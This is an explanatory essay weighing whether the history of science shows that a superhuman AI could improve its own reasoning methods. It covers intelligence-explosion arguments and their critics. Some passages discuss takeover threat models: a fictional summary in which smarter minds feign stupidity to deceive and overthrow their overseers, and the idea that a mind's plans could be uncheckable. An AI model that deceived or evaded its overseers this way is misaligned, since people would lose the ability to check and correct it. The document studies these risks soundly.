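# Does the history of science show that minds can improve their own methods of reasoning, and would a superhuman mind do the same?

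## The argument and what it has to prove

The argument from the history of science is an inference about minds that do not yet exist, based on what people have done with their own. Humans once had poor ways of deciding what to believe. Over some centuries they worked out better ones, now called science, and applied them to their own thinking, with no wiser species to teach them. Some writers on the dangers of AI infer that a superhuman intellect (a mind, or a tightly coordinated group of minds, that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) would devise something better than science and apply it to itself. What people can do with today's methods would then be no guide to what such an intellect could do.

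Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Humans began with poor methods of reasoning.
2. They devised better ones, without a superior teacher.
3. They applied these to their own reasoning and reasoned better.
4. Nothing shows that present methods are the best possible.
5. So a superhuman intellect would devise and apply something better.

A method here is a rule or procedure for forming, testing or rejecting beliefs. Comparing treated patients with untreated ones is a method, and so is tossing a coin to decide who gets the treatment. Step 2 describes bootstrapping, which means using existing methods to find and adopt better ones without help from a better reasoner.

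Steps 1 to 3 are claims about the past, and a historian or psychologist could find evidence against any of them. Step 3 is probably the easiest to challenge, since a civilisation can come to know far more while its members reason about as badly as ever. Step 4 is only the observation that nobody has proved that human reasoning is as good as reasoning can get, so it gives step 5 little support. It leaves open that better reasoning may be possible, but to reach step 5 one has to show that it is possible and that a superhuman mind would achieve it.

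The mathematics of learning offers one reason to think there is room for better methods of reasoning. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described an ideal standard of inference that would find any regularity in a string of symbols and predict how the string continues. No computer can run it, so every real reasoner falls short. In *Self-improving AI*, the computer scientist John Storrs Hall (2007) points out that there appears to be no barrier to better and better approximations. He calls the result only suggestive, and it leaves open what each improvement would require.

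The argument also changes who is doing the improving. "Humans" in steps 2 and 3 could mean individual people or the whole species over many generations, while step 5 is about one mind or one close-knit group. If the improvement came from collective inquiry (many people finding and checking knowledge through publication, criticism, training and shared tools), then step 5 needs more support than it seems to.

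### Knowledge, method and machinery

A thinker can improve what it believes, how it decides what to believe, and what it thinks with. For example, a woman who gets headaches suspects red wine, reads that wine brings on headaches in some people, and stops drinking it. She has improved her knowledge by changing one belief, but nothing else about her thinking has changed.

Then she notices that she remembers the evenings when a headache followed wine and forgets the evenings when none did. So she asks a friend to toss a coin on each of twenty evenings to decide whether to pour her wine or a drink she cannot tell from it. She writes down how she feels before she learns which one she drank. This method is better because it corrects a fault in her memory that she could not have fixed by trying harder to remember, and it will work equally well for testing cheese or late nights.

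Her machinery is the brain that does all this. If it could remember every meal and headache of the last ten years perfectly, or weigh forty possible causes at once, she would get far more out of the same rule for testing wine. But she has no way to make that change, and can do little more to improve how her brain works than drink coffee and sleep well.

The human history in steps 2 and 3 is almost entirely about knowledge and method, and one of the main disputes about the argument is whether that makes it a poor guide to machines. An AI system's machinery is its weights, code and hardware. Engineers can alter these, and a capable enough system might be able to as well. Method and machinery are also less distinct in an AI system, because a programmer can write a new procedure into the same code that does the thinking.

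In this argument, "the scientific method" means a family of practices, including controlled comparison, random assignment, blinding (keeping people ignorant of who got what), measurement with a stated error, replication, and the publication of results for others to attack. Some sciences cannot use all of them, since astronomers cannot assign stars to groups at random and geologists cannot rerun the ice ages. People also adopted these practices at very different times, and random assignment became routine only in the twentieth century. "Something better than science" might therefore mean one more practice of the same kind, a better way of choosing among the existing ones, or a procedure with no human counterpart. Step 5 is much easier to believe on the first two readings.

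### Four conclusions of rising strength

People who accept the five steps often go on to conclude more than step 5. At least four claims travel together under its name:

- **Existence:** methods better than those of present science exist.
- **Discovery:** a superhuman mind would find them and take them up.
- **Compounding:** the gains would build on each other, with each better method making the next one easier to find.
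- **Outrunning:** all this would happen too fast, or too opaquely, for people to respond.

Each claim can be true while the next is false. A better method might exist but lie beyond any feasible search. A superhuman mind might find one and then get stuck. Compounding is a case of recursive self-improvement, in which improvements also raise the ability to make further ones. It fails if returns diminish quickly enough, with each further gain taking more effort than the last.

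Compounding growth need not outpace people's ability to respond, either. Yudkowsky (2013) describes a good example in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, though he uses it for a different purpose and disclaims any argument by analogy. In the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 further neutrons. The reaction therefore grew without levelling off, but it took two minutes to double because the growth depended on a small share of neutrons that arrived late. Enrico Fermi let it climb for twenty-eight minutes and then shut it down. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had reached a factor of 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. A process with a multiplication factor above one can therefore sustain its own growth and still leave people time to react, if the delay in the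 loop is long enough. The world economy has compounded for a long time, and people have mostly had time to respond.

Of the four, an argument for catastrophic risk needs outrunning, or something near it, because a danger that people can see and halt in time is much smaller. Such arguments usually derive outrunning from compounding. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues describe machines that make themselves smarter, spot further openings for improvement and quickly leave human intelligence far behind. Their institute set out to prevent a catastrophe from this process. But the opaque form of outrunning does not require compounding. A single new method would be enough if it gave results that people had to act on and could not check.

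The speed doesn't have to come from better methods either. Hall calculates that if computing kept improving at its historical pace for ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software, at the same cost, would run a thousand times as fast as a person. It would read a book in a second and produce a human lifetime's intellectual output in a couple of weeks, using only human-level reasoning. So refuting the historical argument would not refute the case for catastrophic risk, which has other supports.

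Proving all four conclusions would not establish that case either, because none of them covers what the superhuman mind would want. Yudkowsky therefore adds three theses. The first is that minds can have almost any preferences, however intelligent they are. The second is that what people value is too complex to fit into a simple instruction. The third is that most goals give a mind reason to acquire matter and energy, including what people depend on. He says explicitly that very fast self-improvement could turn out well or badly, depending on the system's goals.

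Keeping the conclusions separate helps in debate. Yudkowsky complains of exchanges in which someone dismisses rapid self-improvement because regulators would stop it, then dismisses the concern that regulators are too weak because rapid self-improvement is impossible, so neither point is considered on its own. The same can happen here if someone treats doubts about the speed of improvement as doubts about whether a better method exists.

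### Good's argument from design

An older argument reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it beyond question. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The excerpt on Gizmodo bears on this condition, which later quotations often omit.

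Good's argument does not depend on how humans came to reason well. It would still hold if people had stumbled on an ultraintelligent machine without ever improving a method of reasoning. It relies on the ability to design, and on the observation that a designed machine can have that ability too, so machines can design better machines. In the historical argument, minds use their methods of reasoning to improve those methods, so the argument would apply even to a mind that could not build or alter anything.

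In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers restated Good's reasoning as explicit premises and argued that it depends mainly on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each generation is δ times as capable as its maker, then capability grows by a factor of δⁿ after n generations, and a hundredfold rise takes log 100 / log δ generations. At 10% a generation, that is 49 generations. Chalmers also considers what happens if a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5%, and so on. In that case, capability levels off about 21% above its starting point. He thinks such diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion, but he still finds the thesis somewhat plausible, partly because small differences in ability among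 human designers seem to make large differences to what they design.

A second weak point in Good's argument, which Chalmers notes, is that design ability might grow explosively without other abilities growing with it. Chalmers treats the link between design ability and the capacity to do science as a substantive open question, though an easier one than the link between design ability and happiness. Machines could in principle keep designing better designers while still testing beliefs much as human scientists do. Good declined to predict on this point, writing that the later machines would be the work of ultraintelligent designers, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

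Hall comes closer to the historical argument, and he shows that little of its alarming conclusion follows from its premises. Individual scientists forget, age and get stuck in the assumptions of their day, but the scientific community keeps getting past its own limits, often by suppressing intuitions that people are born with, such as that the ground is fixed and that "down" is the same direction everywhere. Hall argues that if people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build one that emulates the whole community, and he sees no upper bound on what it could learn. But he expects the process to be slow, because starting it would take a community of machines at the level of research scientists. He also thinks people could, given enough time, learn whatever the machines discover. In his view the machines would differ from people in speed and capacity but not in kind,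 which is nearly the opposite of what people who use the argument to warn about AI risk want to show.

### Existence proof, analogy and trend

An appeal to history can be any of three inferences, and writers move between them without always marking the change.

An existence proof shows that something can happen by giving a case where it did. Hall's example is the living cell, which shows that a machine can reproduce itself even though no manufacturing system that engineers have built can do so. Chalmers similarly argues that human-level intelligence is attainable because evolution produced it without foresight. If steps 1 to 3 of the argument from science hold, the human record shows that reasoners with poor methods can reach better ones unaided. Hall reports a dictum in AI research, the "bootstrap fallacy", according to which the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit is a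 mistake. Behind this dictum are decades of learning programs that stopped improving. The human case is evidence against any version of it on which a flawed reasoner cannot improve its reasoning at all. It cannot settle whether improvement can continue without limit, because human progress so far has been limited. Nor can we infer much from one success about how likely such successes are. Chalmers allows that the evolution of intelligence might have needed an enormous amount of luck, and the same could be true of the rise of science.

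The argument from people to a superhuman mind is an analogy: people improved their methods, a superhuman mind resembles them in the relevant ways, so it would improve its methods too. The strength of the argument depends on whether the resemblance includes whatever caused the improvement in people. Other analogies are easy to find that support the opposite conclusion. Hall, setting out the case against his own view, notes that chimpanzees learn a good deal but will never build even a chimp-level AI, however long they work at it. Humans may have a similar ceiling a little higher up, and so may a superhuman mind. Yudkowsky describes the same problem in choosing what to compare self-improving AI with. The inventor Ray Kurzweil compares it with the steady improvement of computer chips, the economist Robin Hanson with the coming of farming and industry, and one online commenter with past beliefs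 that a new world was about to arrive, all of which were wrong. At best, an analogy makes it reasonable to expect that a superhuman mind would look for better methods and have some success, but it gives no rate of improvement.

A trend projected forward does give a rate, so it is the most useful of the three for compounding and outrunning, but it is also the easiest to invalidate. Hall relies on one when he says that science and technology have improved themselves exponentially. Yudkowsky objects to such projections with an argument borrowed from the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had observed a stable trade-off between inflation and unemployment while the American central bank was trying to hold inflation down. When the bank changed its policy, people changed their expectations and the trade-off shifted. A trend is safe to extend only while its causes stay the same. Chip speeds doubled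 every eighteen months with human engineers thinking at a constant speed. If the engineers ran on the chips, each doubling would also double the speed of their thinking. A naive calculation then gives one doubling in eighteen months, another in nine, another in four and a half, and infinite speed after thirty-six. Yudkowsky does not believe that figure; he claims only that the old curve would no longer hold and that the new one would be steeper.

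According to Yudkowsky, Hanson replies that inventing hidden causes is far too easy, and that people should test their abstractions on nearby cases before trusting them on remote ones. Hanson himself projects from the spacing of past economic transitions that the economy will double every week to every month in the next growth mode. Yudkowsky thinks this is more than anyone could know. Anyone projecting progress in methods of reasoning would face a problem even before that, because it is unclear what to plot. Economic output and transistor counts can be plotted, but neither measures how well people decide what to believe, and either could rise for decades simply because more researchers were using the methods of 1950.

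## The case that a superhuman mind would improve on science

People who expect a superhuman mind to improve on science have to explain why its progress would not stall, as it did in the learning programs behind the "bootstrap fallacy" dictum. Hall describes some programs that learned from experience, but only within an area that their programmers had fixed beforehand. Others were general, but "learned" only when someone programmed new knowledge into them. The two that came closest to open-ended learning, Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, seemed to work well at first and then stopped making progress.

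Hall responds to this record by asking whether learning has a threshold above which a program can improve itself without limit. He calls this "universality", a term borrowed from computing. A computer above a certain level of design is universal, meaning that with enough time and memory it can carry out any computation that any other computer can. If learning has a similar threshold, chimpanzees and the failed programs may have fallen below it, and their failures would be little evidence about machines above it. If people built a machine as intelligent as themselves, that would not show that they were above the threshold, only that minds at their level can make more minds at that level.

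The main theoretical reason to doubt that any such level exists is inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some patterns over others before it has seen the evidence. A strong bias makes learning fast but confines it to problems that suit the bias, while a weak one leaves too many possibilities to search. Any learner that works would then have limited generality. Hall replies partly that evolution faced the same problem. Every structure that evolution builds increases the number of things it could build next, so its search should have become unmanageable, as it did for Lenat's programs, and evolution should have stopped at single-celled life. Since it didn't, something must keep the search manageable, and Hall thinks engineers could probably adapt it for software if they found out what it is.

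Hall finds another argument more compelling, which is that the scientific community has no apparent upper bound on what it can learn, and that human-level machines could emulate the community and so could also learn without limit. But an upper bound could exist without being apparent, because anyone subject to such a limit is badly placed to see it. Hall mentions this problem when he discusses many people's feeling that they could learn anything given enough time. The feeling proves little, because people are not conscious of what they are not conscious of. The same problem applies to the scientific community, though he does not say so, because a list of the theories that scientists have overturned includes only the limits they got past. Learning could also go on forever without exceeding some fixed level, as in Chalmers's series of shrinking gains.

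Hall's evidence also doesn't quite match his definition of universality, which is the ability to improve oneself without limit. The evidence is about how much science can learn. A community could add to its knowledge for ever, for example by cataloguing new beetle species or distant galaxies, without improving how it decides what to believe.

The step from one machine to a whole community is easier to accept, since software can be copied, but Hall's own reply to the problem of inductive bias complicates it. He says that individuals often have the wrong bias, while the community can try many biases until one fits some part of reality. His example of the lone dissenter is Alfred Wegener, who argued for continental drift against the orthodoxy of his field. A thousand copies of one program would all start with the same bias, so their builders would have to make them differ in useful ways. Hall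 also suspects that the average person falls just short of universality, so he sets the bar at research scientists, whose IQs he puts at about 140.

With those repairs, the argument makes it plausible that machines could take science as far as it can go, and do so sooner. It gives less support to the idea that they could find something better than science, because Hall expects such machines to differ from people only in speed and capacity.

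### Whether humans are near the limit

Yudkowsky's version of the case does not require improvement to be unlimited. In *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that civilisation as a whole is what improves itself, that science may be the closest observable thing to a recursively self-improving AI, and that science advances at a steady, linear pace. Yudkowsky answered him the same year in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. He broadly agrees that science has not sped up lately, but he thinks people are mostly doing it wrong. He also asks why anyone should suppose that humans are at "the upper bound of being-good-at-science" when chimpanzees were not.

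Yudkowsky thinks the cleverest people who ever lived don't show even roughly how capable a mind can be, because all humans have nearly the same brain. Suppose a new mental ability depended on ten genes, each carried by half the population. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too few for natural selection to favour the combination. Complex abilities therefore have to be common to the whole species, so Einstein cannot have had much mental equipment that other people lack. His brain also wasn't a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than theirs, so the gap between him and an average physicist is a poor guide to what a differently built mind could do.

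Even if a bound exists, it might be very high. Yudkowsky calls "bounded, therefore harmless" a fallacy. He gives the example of a supernova, which is not infinitely hot but would still kill someone in a fireproof suit.

One weakness of the comparison with chimpanzees is that they do no science at all, rather than doing it less well than people. The difference may be a threshold that our ancestors crossed once, as Hall thinks. He points out that Neanderthals had brains about 10% bigger than ours but kept essentially the same technology for a hundred thousand years. He concludes that modern humans had acquired a general ability to learn that Neanderthals lacked. If he is right, there need not be another such step above us.

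Yudkowsky thinks of reasoning as more like a ladder, and he illustrates it with coin tosses. Suppose someone has to predict a coin that may be biased. One rule is to give heads a 73% chance every time, which is ideal if that happens to be the coin's bias and poor for most other coins. The rule of succession, which the mathematician Laplace made famous, is more general. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of

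(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, the rule still gives tails a one in six chance. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives heads about two in three. Within a couple of hundred tosses, its estimate will be close to the true bias of any coin. But if the tosses keep repeating heads, tails, tails, the rule will still give heads about a one in three chance on every toss, while a person soon spots the pattern and predicts almost every toss correctly. Solomonoff's ideal standard would be more general still.

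This defines "a better method" fairly exactly, as a rule that does well in more of the environments that the world actually contains. It also answers Chollet's appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving procedure beats chance across all possible problems. Most of those problems come from worlds without any pattern, where a thousand heads in a row would tell you nothing about the next toss, and we don't live in such a world. The inductive-bias objection is somewhat weaker too, because a general rule can perform nearly as well as a specialized one. Even on the 73% coin, Laplace's rule soon does almost as well as the rule designed for it.

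So there is room to improve on human reasoning. But the only better method Yudkowsky names is Solomonoff induction, which no computer can carry out, and he leaves open how many usable methods lie between it and ours.

### What AlphaGo Zero showed

Yudkowsky takes his example of a machine that surpassed people from the board game Go. Human players have spent centuries working out how to play it well, and they pass on what they know through teachers and recorded games. AlphaGo, the first program to beat world champions, learned largely from millions of moves by human experts. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that started with only the rules.

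AlphaGo Zero started by playing random moves against itself. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who would win, and a search procedure used both to look ahead and chose better moves than the network would have alone. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's moves and the eventual winner. Each improved network made the next round of search stronger. Within a couple of days and five million games, the program was playing better than any human. It then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a champion.

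MIRI's reply to Chollet also argues that if a program can surpass everything people know about Go, there is no strong reason why an "AGI Zero" could not surpass what people know about reasoning well and doing science. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) also counts the Go result as some evidence for his side of a long argument with Robin Hanson over how abruptly AI might advance.

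AlphaGo Zero refutes the general claim that no single system can get much further on a problem than human civilisation has after a lot of effort. Yudkowsky says the chess computer Deep Blue had already refuted it. People who think science is an exception now have to explain why.

They can fairly answer that Go has fixed rules and a definite result. The program could play millions of games inside a computer because the rules determine exactly what follows from each move, and every game ended with a clear winner. Scientists are still trying to find out the rules, and they may wait years for a result and then disagree about what it means. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that a more general version, AlphaZero, also learned chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). So the approach works beyond Go, but those games also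 have fixed rules and definite results.

Yudkowsky replies that human civilisation also taught itself by "a certain sort of self-play", since no aliens came to teach us. This shows that reasoners can improve without a rulebook. But people did it by trying things out in the world over many centuries, so their example gives no reason to expect a machine to do it in three days.

A less obvious difference is that AlphaGo Zero never changed how it learned. Its designers wrote the procedure for playing, searching and adjusting the network, and that procedure stayed the same from the first game to the last. Yudkowsky himself says that nothing in the episode resembled a "seed AI", his name for an AI that begins improving itself. A machine might still learn about methods of reasoning the way AlphaGo Zero learned about Go, but someone would first have to find a way to score those methods.

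### Science as a system for unreliable reasoners

In a series of essays in 2008, Yudkowsky gave a more direct reason for thinking that science can be improved on. An ideal reasoner would follow probability theory, changing its beliefs exactly as far as each piece of evidence warranted. People do not reason like this, and *Science Doesn't Trust Your Rationality* (2008) argues that the founders of modern science designed their system to account for this. Earlier scholars had trusted Aristotle, but the founders proposed to trust nobody, including themselves.

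Science allows for researchers' stubborn attachment to their own theories and puts it to use. To get a theory accepted, a researcher has to make a new prediction from it, test the prediction by experiment and have others repeat the result, and so has to risk the theory being shown wrong. This can make a group somewhat more trustworthy than its members.

*Faster Than Science* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues that academic science processes evidence very inefficiently. Whenever scientists change their minds for a bad reason, such as following the herd, someone has to produce extra evidence to change them back, which slows science down. A mind that didn't make such mistakes could stop gathering evidence sooner.

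He also argues that good scientists already outpace the system, because they have to choose which hypotheses to test. His argument can be illustrated with a case where the right answer is one of the 4 billion or so equations that 32 binary digits can specify, all equally likely at first. One bit of evidence doubles the odds that an equation is right. It takes about 29 bits to raise the right equation to a probability of 10%, and only about 6 more to get it from 10% to 90%. On this view, a physicist who even thinks of the right equation must already have most of the evidence needed to be confident of it, before anyone has run the experiment. Textbooks on method deal mostly with the last 6 bits and cover very little about how to get the first 29.

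The arithmetic is correct, but a correct guess does not show that the person who made it had all 29 bits. If shared knowledge narrows the choice to a thousand equations, and a thousand physicists each try a different one, one of them will be right without knowing more than the others. A commenter on *Faster Than Science* similarly argues that colleagues and funders judge the plausibility of ideas together, and that the community therefore does the judging that Yudkowsky credits to individuals.

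Yudkowsky answers with the example of Einstein, who was right several times in a row. According to *Einstein's Speed* (2008), Einstein developed general relativity with almost no new data. He asked what the known laws of physics had in common, worked out what a law of gravity with the same pattern would look like, and used an oddity in Mercury's orbit only as a check. Less skilled physicists might have needed decades of further measurements, including clocks flown on aircraft, to reach the same equations. Einstein's actual path was less direct, because his reasoning narrowed the possibilities a great deal but did not take him straight to the answer. Yudkowsky also cautions that people remember whoever got there first on the least evidence and forget the many others whose armchair reasoning failed.

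His favourite example of slowness is weaker. He thinks physicists should have accepted the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics long ago. In this interpretation, every possible outcome of a measurement occurs. Physicists still disagree about it, so the example shows that science was slow to reach the truth only if one already agrees with him.

In *That Alien Message* (2008), Yudkowsky goes much further, claiming that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. titotal, a computational physicist, objects in *could a superintelligence deduce* that no amount of intelligence can replace instruments and experiments that isolate one cause at a time. In a *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defends another part of science that is hard to do by thought alone,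 the exploratory phase when researchers play around with a system before they know what hypothesis to test.

Some features of science, then, make up for human faults, and others would be necessary for any reasoner that has to learn about the world by observing it. Many do both:

| Feature of science | Human fault it offsets | What any reasoner would still need |
|---|---|---|
| A very high bar for evidence | Bias and herd behaviour | Enough evidence to single out one theory |
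| Credit for predictions made in advance | Vanity, and bending a theory to fit old results | A guard against fitting the data too closely |
| Papers and textbooks | Short and faulty memory | A record of its observations |
| Training of successors | Short careers | Little, if it can copy itself |
| Blinding | Seeing what one expects to see | Blinding of human patients, whose expectations affect how they feel |
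| Replication by rivals | Dishonesty and self-deception | Repeated measurement, since instruments fail and samples vary |
| Random assignment | Favouring one group over another | Protection against causes it does not know about |
| Instruments, controlled experiments and exploration | None | All of it |

A superhuman mind could therefore save a lot of time and evidence, mostly in the parts of science that exist to manage scientists. That would be a more modest improvement than a new way of finding things out. The saving also depends on the mind being as reliable as it thinks it is. A machine free of vanity could still have faults that nobody has identified, and it would then need its own way of checking conclusions without trusting whoever reached them. In *Science Doesn't Trust Your Rationality*, Yudkowsky warns human reasoners that letting their own probability calculations override the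 verdict of science "is not a trivial step". A former member of his online community argues more harshly in *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* that a preference for thought experiments over real ones inevitably leads to errors.

### Plans that nobody could recognise in advance

Yudkowsky warns that a mind that understood more of the world could act in ways people would not foresee. His example in MIRI's reply to Chollet is an air conditioner, which compresses a gas, heating it, releases the heat outdoors, and then lets the gas expand, which cools it. Someone in 1517 who saw the complete design would not have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how the pressure of a gas affects its temperature. Yudkowsky calls this "strong cognitive uncontainability". People trying to anticipate a superhuman mind would be in the same position, and could rule out only the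 strategies that rest on laws they already know.

*That Alien Message* tells the same story with humans as the smarter minds. They turn out to be living in a simulation run by slower and duller aliens. They work out the aliens' physics and psychology, pretend to be stupid, and take over the aliens' world in what seems to the aliens like three days. The aliens can see every message the humans send them and still have no idea what is going on. The story is fiction and proves nothing about machines, but it illustrates the fear that a superhuman mind could deceive us in the same way.

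The air conditioner is an example of better knowledge rather than better methods, though, and a mind that used ordinary science very quickly could also discover laws that people do not know. The example also suggests how people could check a machine's design, at least if the machine is willing to explain itself. Someone in 1517 could have pumped air into a closed vessel, felt it grow warm and begun to understand the design, or built the device and seen whether the room got cooler. These checks help little if the machine hides what it is doing or if its plan has effects that people cannot undo.

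## The case that only societies improve their methods

The statistician Ronald Fisher did as much as anyone to make random assignment routine, and he is about as close as the history of science comes to a lone inventor of a method. But he used a theory of probability that mathematicians had been building since the 1650s, and he worked at an English agricultural station whose staff had been recording crop yields since the 1840s. His method spread because other people could read his books and copy his designs. Some critics of the argument from history think every case is like this. They argue that no single mind has ever improved its own methods unaided, so "humans" in step 2 can only mean human societies, and history contains no precedent for a lone superhuman mind doing it.

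### Thinking with other people's tools

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made this case in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, an essay in *The New Yorker* in March 2021. In a passage that Choe Lab (2021) excerpted, he observes that simple tools help people make complex ones, and that this applies to tools for thinking as well as to hammers and lathes. His examples are double-entry bookkeeping and Cartesian coordinates. Coordinates give every point on a plane a pair of numbers, which turns a question about where a line meets a circle into an equation. This lets a schoolchild solve problems that took ingenuity in ancient Greece, and it allowed Newton and Leibniz to develop calculus. Chiang thinks people are no more intelligent than they used to be but have more of these tools, which they use to invent more powerful ones. He calls this recursive self-improvement, and says it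 happens to civilisation as a whole and not to individuals.

So Chiang accepts that improvements lead to further improvements, but he denies that one mind can manage this in isolation. According to the science-fiction writer Jetse de Vries, in *Until Its Time Comes*, Chiang's example of the scale required is the Manhattan Project, which took the combined populations of the United States and Europe to put together. The physicists who designed the first atomic bombs were a tiny fraction of those people, but they could have done little without universities, factories and mines.

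François Chollet's 2017 essay goes further and places most of human intelligence outside the brain. MIRI's reply quotes a passage in which he imagines someone of great natural ability born ten thousand years ago, who would probably have spoken one language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. Chollet says a scientist today hands much of a problem over to computers, colleagues, paper notes and mathematical notation. *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, by the entrepreneur Florent Crivello, quotes another passage, in which Chollet says the scientist's own thinking may matter no more to the whole process than one transistor does to a chip. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) distinguishes "intelligence", an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", the more general ability to solve problems, for example with technology.

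Chollet concludes that a lone machine could not build its own successor. Of the billions of people who have lived, none has designed an intelligence greater than their own while working alone, and he expects that a superhuman AI couldn't either.

This inference is weaker than the description it rests on. A person working alone has one short lifetime, a poor memory and only the notes he can write himself. Yudkowsky asks why a machine with a larger, faster brain and built-in computing tools should be held back in the same way. He also questions Chollet's claim that brains were never much of a bottleneck in designing AI. If AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, with computers to use but no new experiments in physics or biology, Yudkowsky would still expect progress to speed up, perhaps fiftyfold. The figure is a guess, but any large speed-up would mean brains had been a bottleneck.

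Chollet also cites feral children, who grow up without human company and never acquire language afterwards, though he admits that such evidence is scarce. Yudkowsky replies that the visual cortex also develops poorly without anything to look at, but that doesn't mean the ability to see is stored in the surroundings. A brain can evolve to depend on anything that is always present, and human children have always had other humans around them. So the feral children show that a human brain needs company to develop, but they are weak evidence about a machine that didn't evolve.

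Crivello objects that individuals matter more than Chollet allows. In 1905 many physicists had better jobs than Einstein, more time and more colleagues to talk to, but Einstein discovered special relativity while working as a patent clerk. Shared tools evidently don't determine who makes a discovery. But Einstein used the same mathematics and published experiments as everyone else, and Chollet's point is that he would have got nowhere without them.

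### Earlier leaps in intelligence

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), who all hold posts at Google, apply the same idea to history. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, they claim that every previous leap in intelligence came from a new social unit of thinking, not from better individual brains. They say primate intelligence rose with the size of the social group, not with the difficulty of the habitat. Language then let knowledge build up over generations without anyone having to work it all out again. Writing, law and bureaucracy put social intelligence into institutions that could plan further ahead than any of their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand what they did for the economy, so the system was in effect more intelligent than he was.

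They expect the next leap to follow the pattern, with billions of people and even more AI agents forming a mixed society whose intelligence grows the way a city does. They call the picture of one mind lifting itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong" in its most fundamental assumption. (They also find support in the debate-like reasoning of some AI models.)

Their examples support the thesis to different degrees. The usual evidence about primates is that species with larger groups have larger brains for their size, which suggests that social life led to better individual brains. Language probably required changes in the brain too. Writing and bureaucracy support the thesis better, because they appeared too recently and spread too fast for evolution to explain them. But the grain office mostly shows that an organisation can do more than its members understand, which doesn't establish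 that it got better at deciding what to believe.

### Why more minds invent more

Research on cultural evolution offers a mechanism. Joseph Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna argue that social life and learning from others have driven human inventiveness, and even IQ. According to *Animal and human innovation*, they reject the view that inventions come from unusually inventive people. They describe a society as a "collective brain" whose ideas don't depend on any particular inventor, just as a thought doesn't depend on any particular neuron.

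In *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* (2022), Schimmelpfennig, Razek, Muthukrishna and colleagues attribute most large innovations to lucky accidents and new combinations of existing ideas. The world is too complicated for anyone to work out most solutions by understanding causes. How fast a society innovates therefore depends on its size, how well connected its members are, how accurately they pass on what they know, and how much their knowledge differs. More of each helps only up to a point. For example, people in a small group who are all in constant contact tend to conform and stop producing different ideas.

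In 2014, Muthukrishna, Henrich and two colleagues tested how the number of teachers available to learners affects skill over time. They used chains of ten laboratory "generations", in which each group of newcomers learned from the one before. Some newcomers could learn from only one predecessor, while others could learn from five. In an image-editing task, performance improved over the generations when newcomers had five teachers, but not when they had one. A second experiment began with people trained to tie complicated knots. Later generations lost the skill in both conditions, but faster with only one teacher. By the last generation of each experiment, everyone with five teachers did better than everyone with one. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* counts the study among those that can separate cause from association, which evidence from real societies seldom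 can.

Five teachers also provide more lessons than one, so the advantage might come from extra practice. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* describes an experiment in which some people learned twice from the same demonstrator and others learned once from each of two demonstrators. The second group learned more, although both had the same number of lessons, so variety itself seems to help.

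These are good experiments on skills. Anyone can see whether a knot holds or an image looks right, but it may take decades to find out whether a method of reasoning works well. It is plausible that larger groups also find better methods of reasoning, but the experiments do not test this.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' model of the division of labour also suggests why human societies might be a poor guide to machines. In a society with *M* fields of knowledge, where each person has a brain of capacity *b*, a specialist reaches skill *b* in one field, while someone who studies everything reaches only *b*/*M* in each. With a capacity of 12 and four fields, the specialist reaches 12 in one field and the generalist reaches 3 in each. Specialists know more, but have so little in common that they struggle to work together. A larger population can support more specialists, which is why New York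 has doctors who treat only one part of the kidney, while a small town has a general physician.

The trade-off exists because *b* is small. If there were a thousand fields, a single mind with a thousand times a human's capacity could know every field as well as a human specialist knows one, without the misunderstandings that arise between colleagues. It might still benefit from working with other minds, but it would lack one of the main reasons that people need to.

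### A rule for arguing in public

The philosopher Michael Strevens thinks modern science depends on one social invention, a narrow rule about what counts as an argument. In *The Knowledge Machine* (2020) he calls it the iron rule. It requires scientists to settle their disagreements by empirical tests and to leave everything else out of their official publications. A physicist may believe a theory, and even spend his life on it, because it is beautiful or fits his religion, but he can't use those reasons as arguments in a journal.

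The rule doesn't require anyone to reason better in private. After the solar eclipse of 1919, Arthur Eddington, who already favoured general relativity, played down a set of photographs that agreed better with Newton's theory of gravity. Strevens regards this sort of partiality as normal. Science worked despite it because Eddington still had to argue from measurements, and other astronomers could measure later eclipses.

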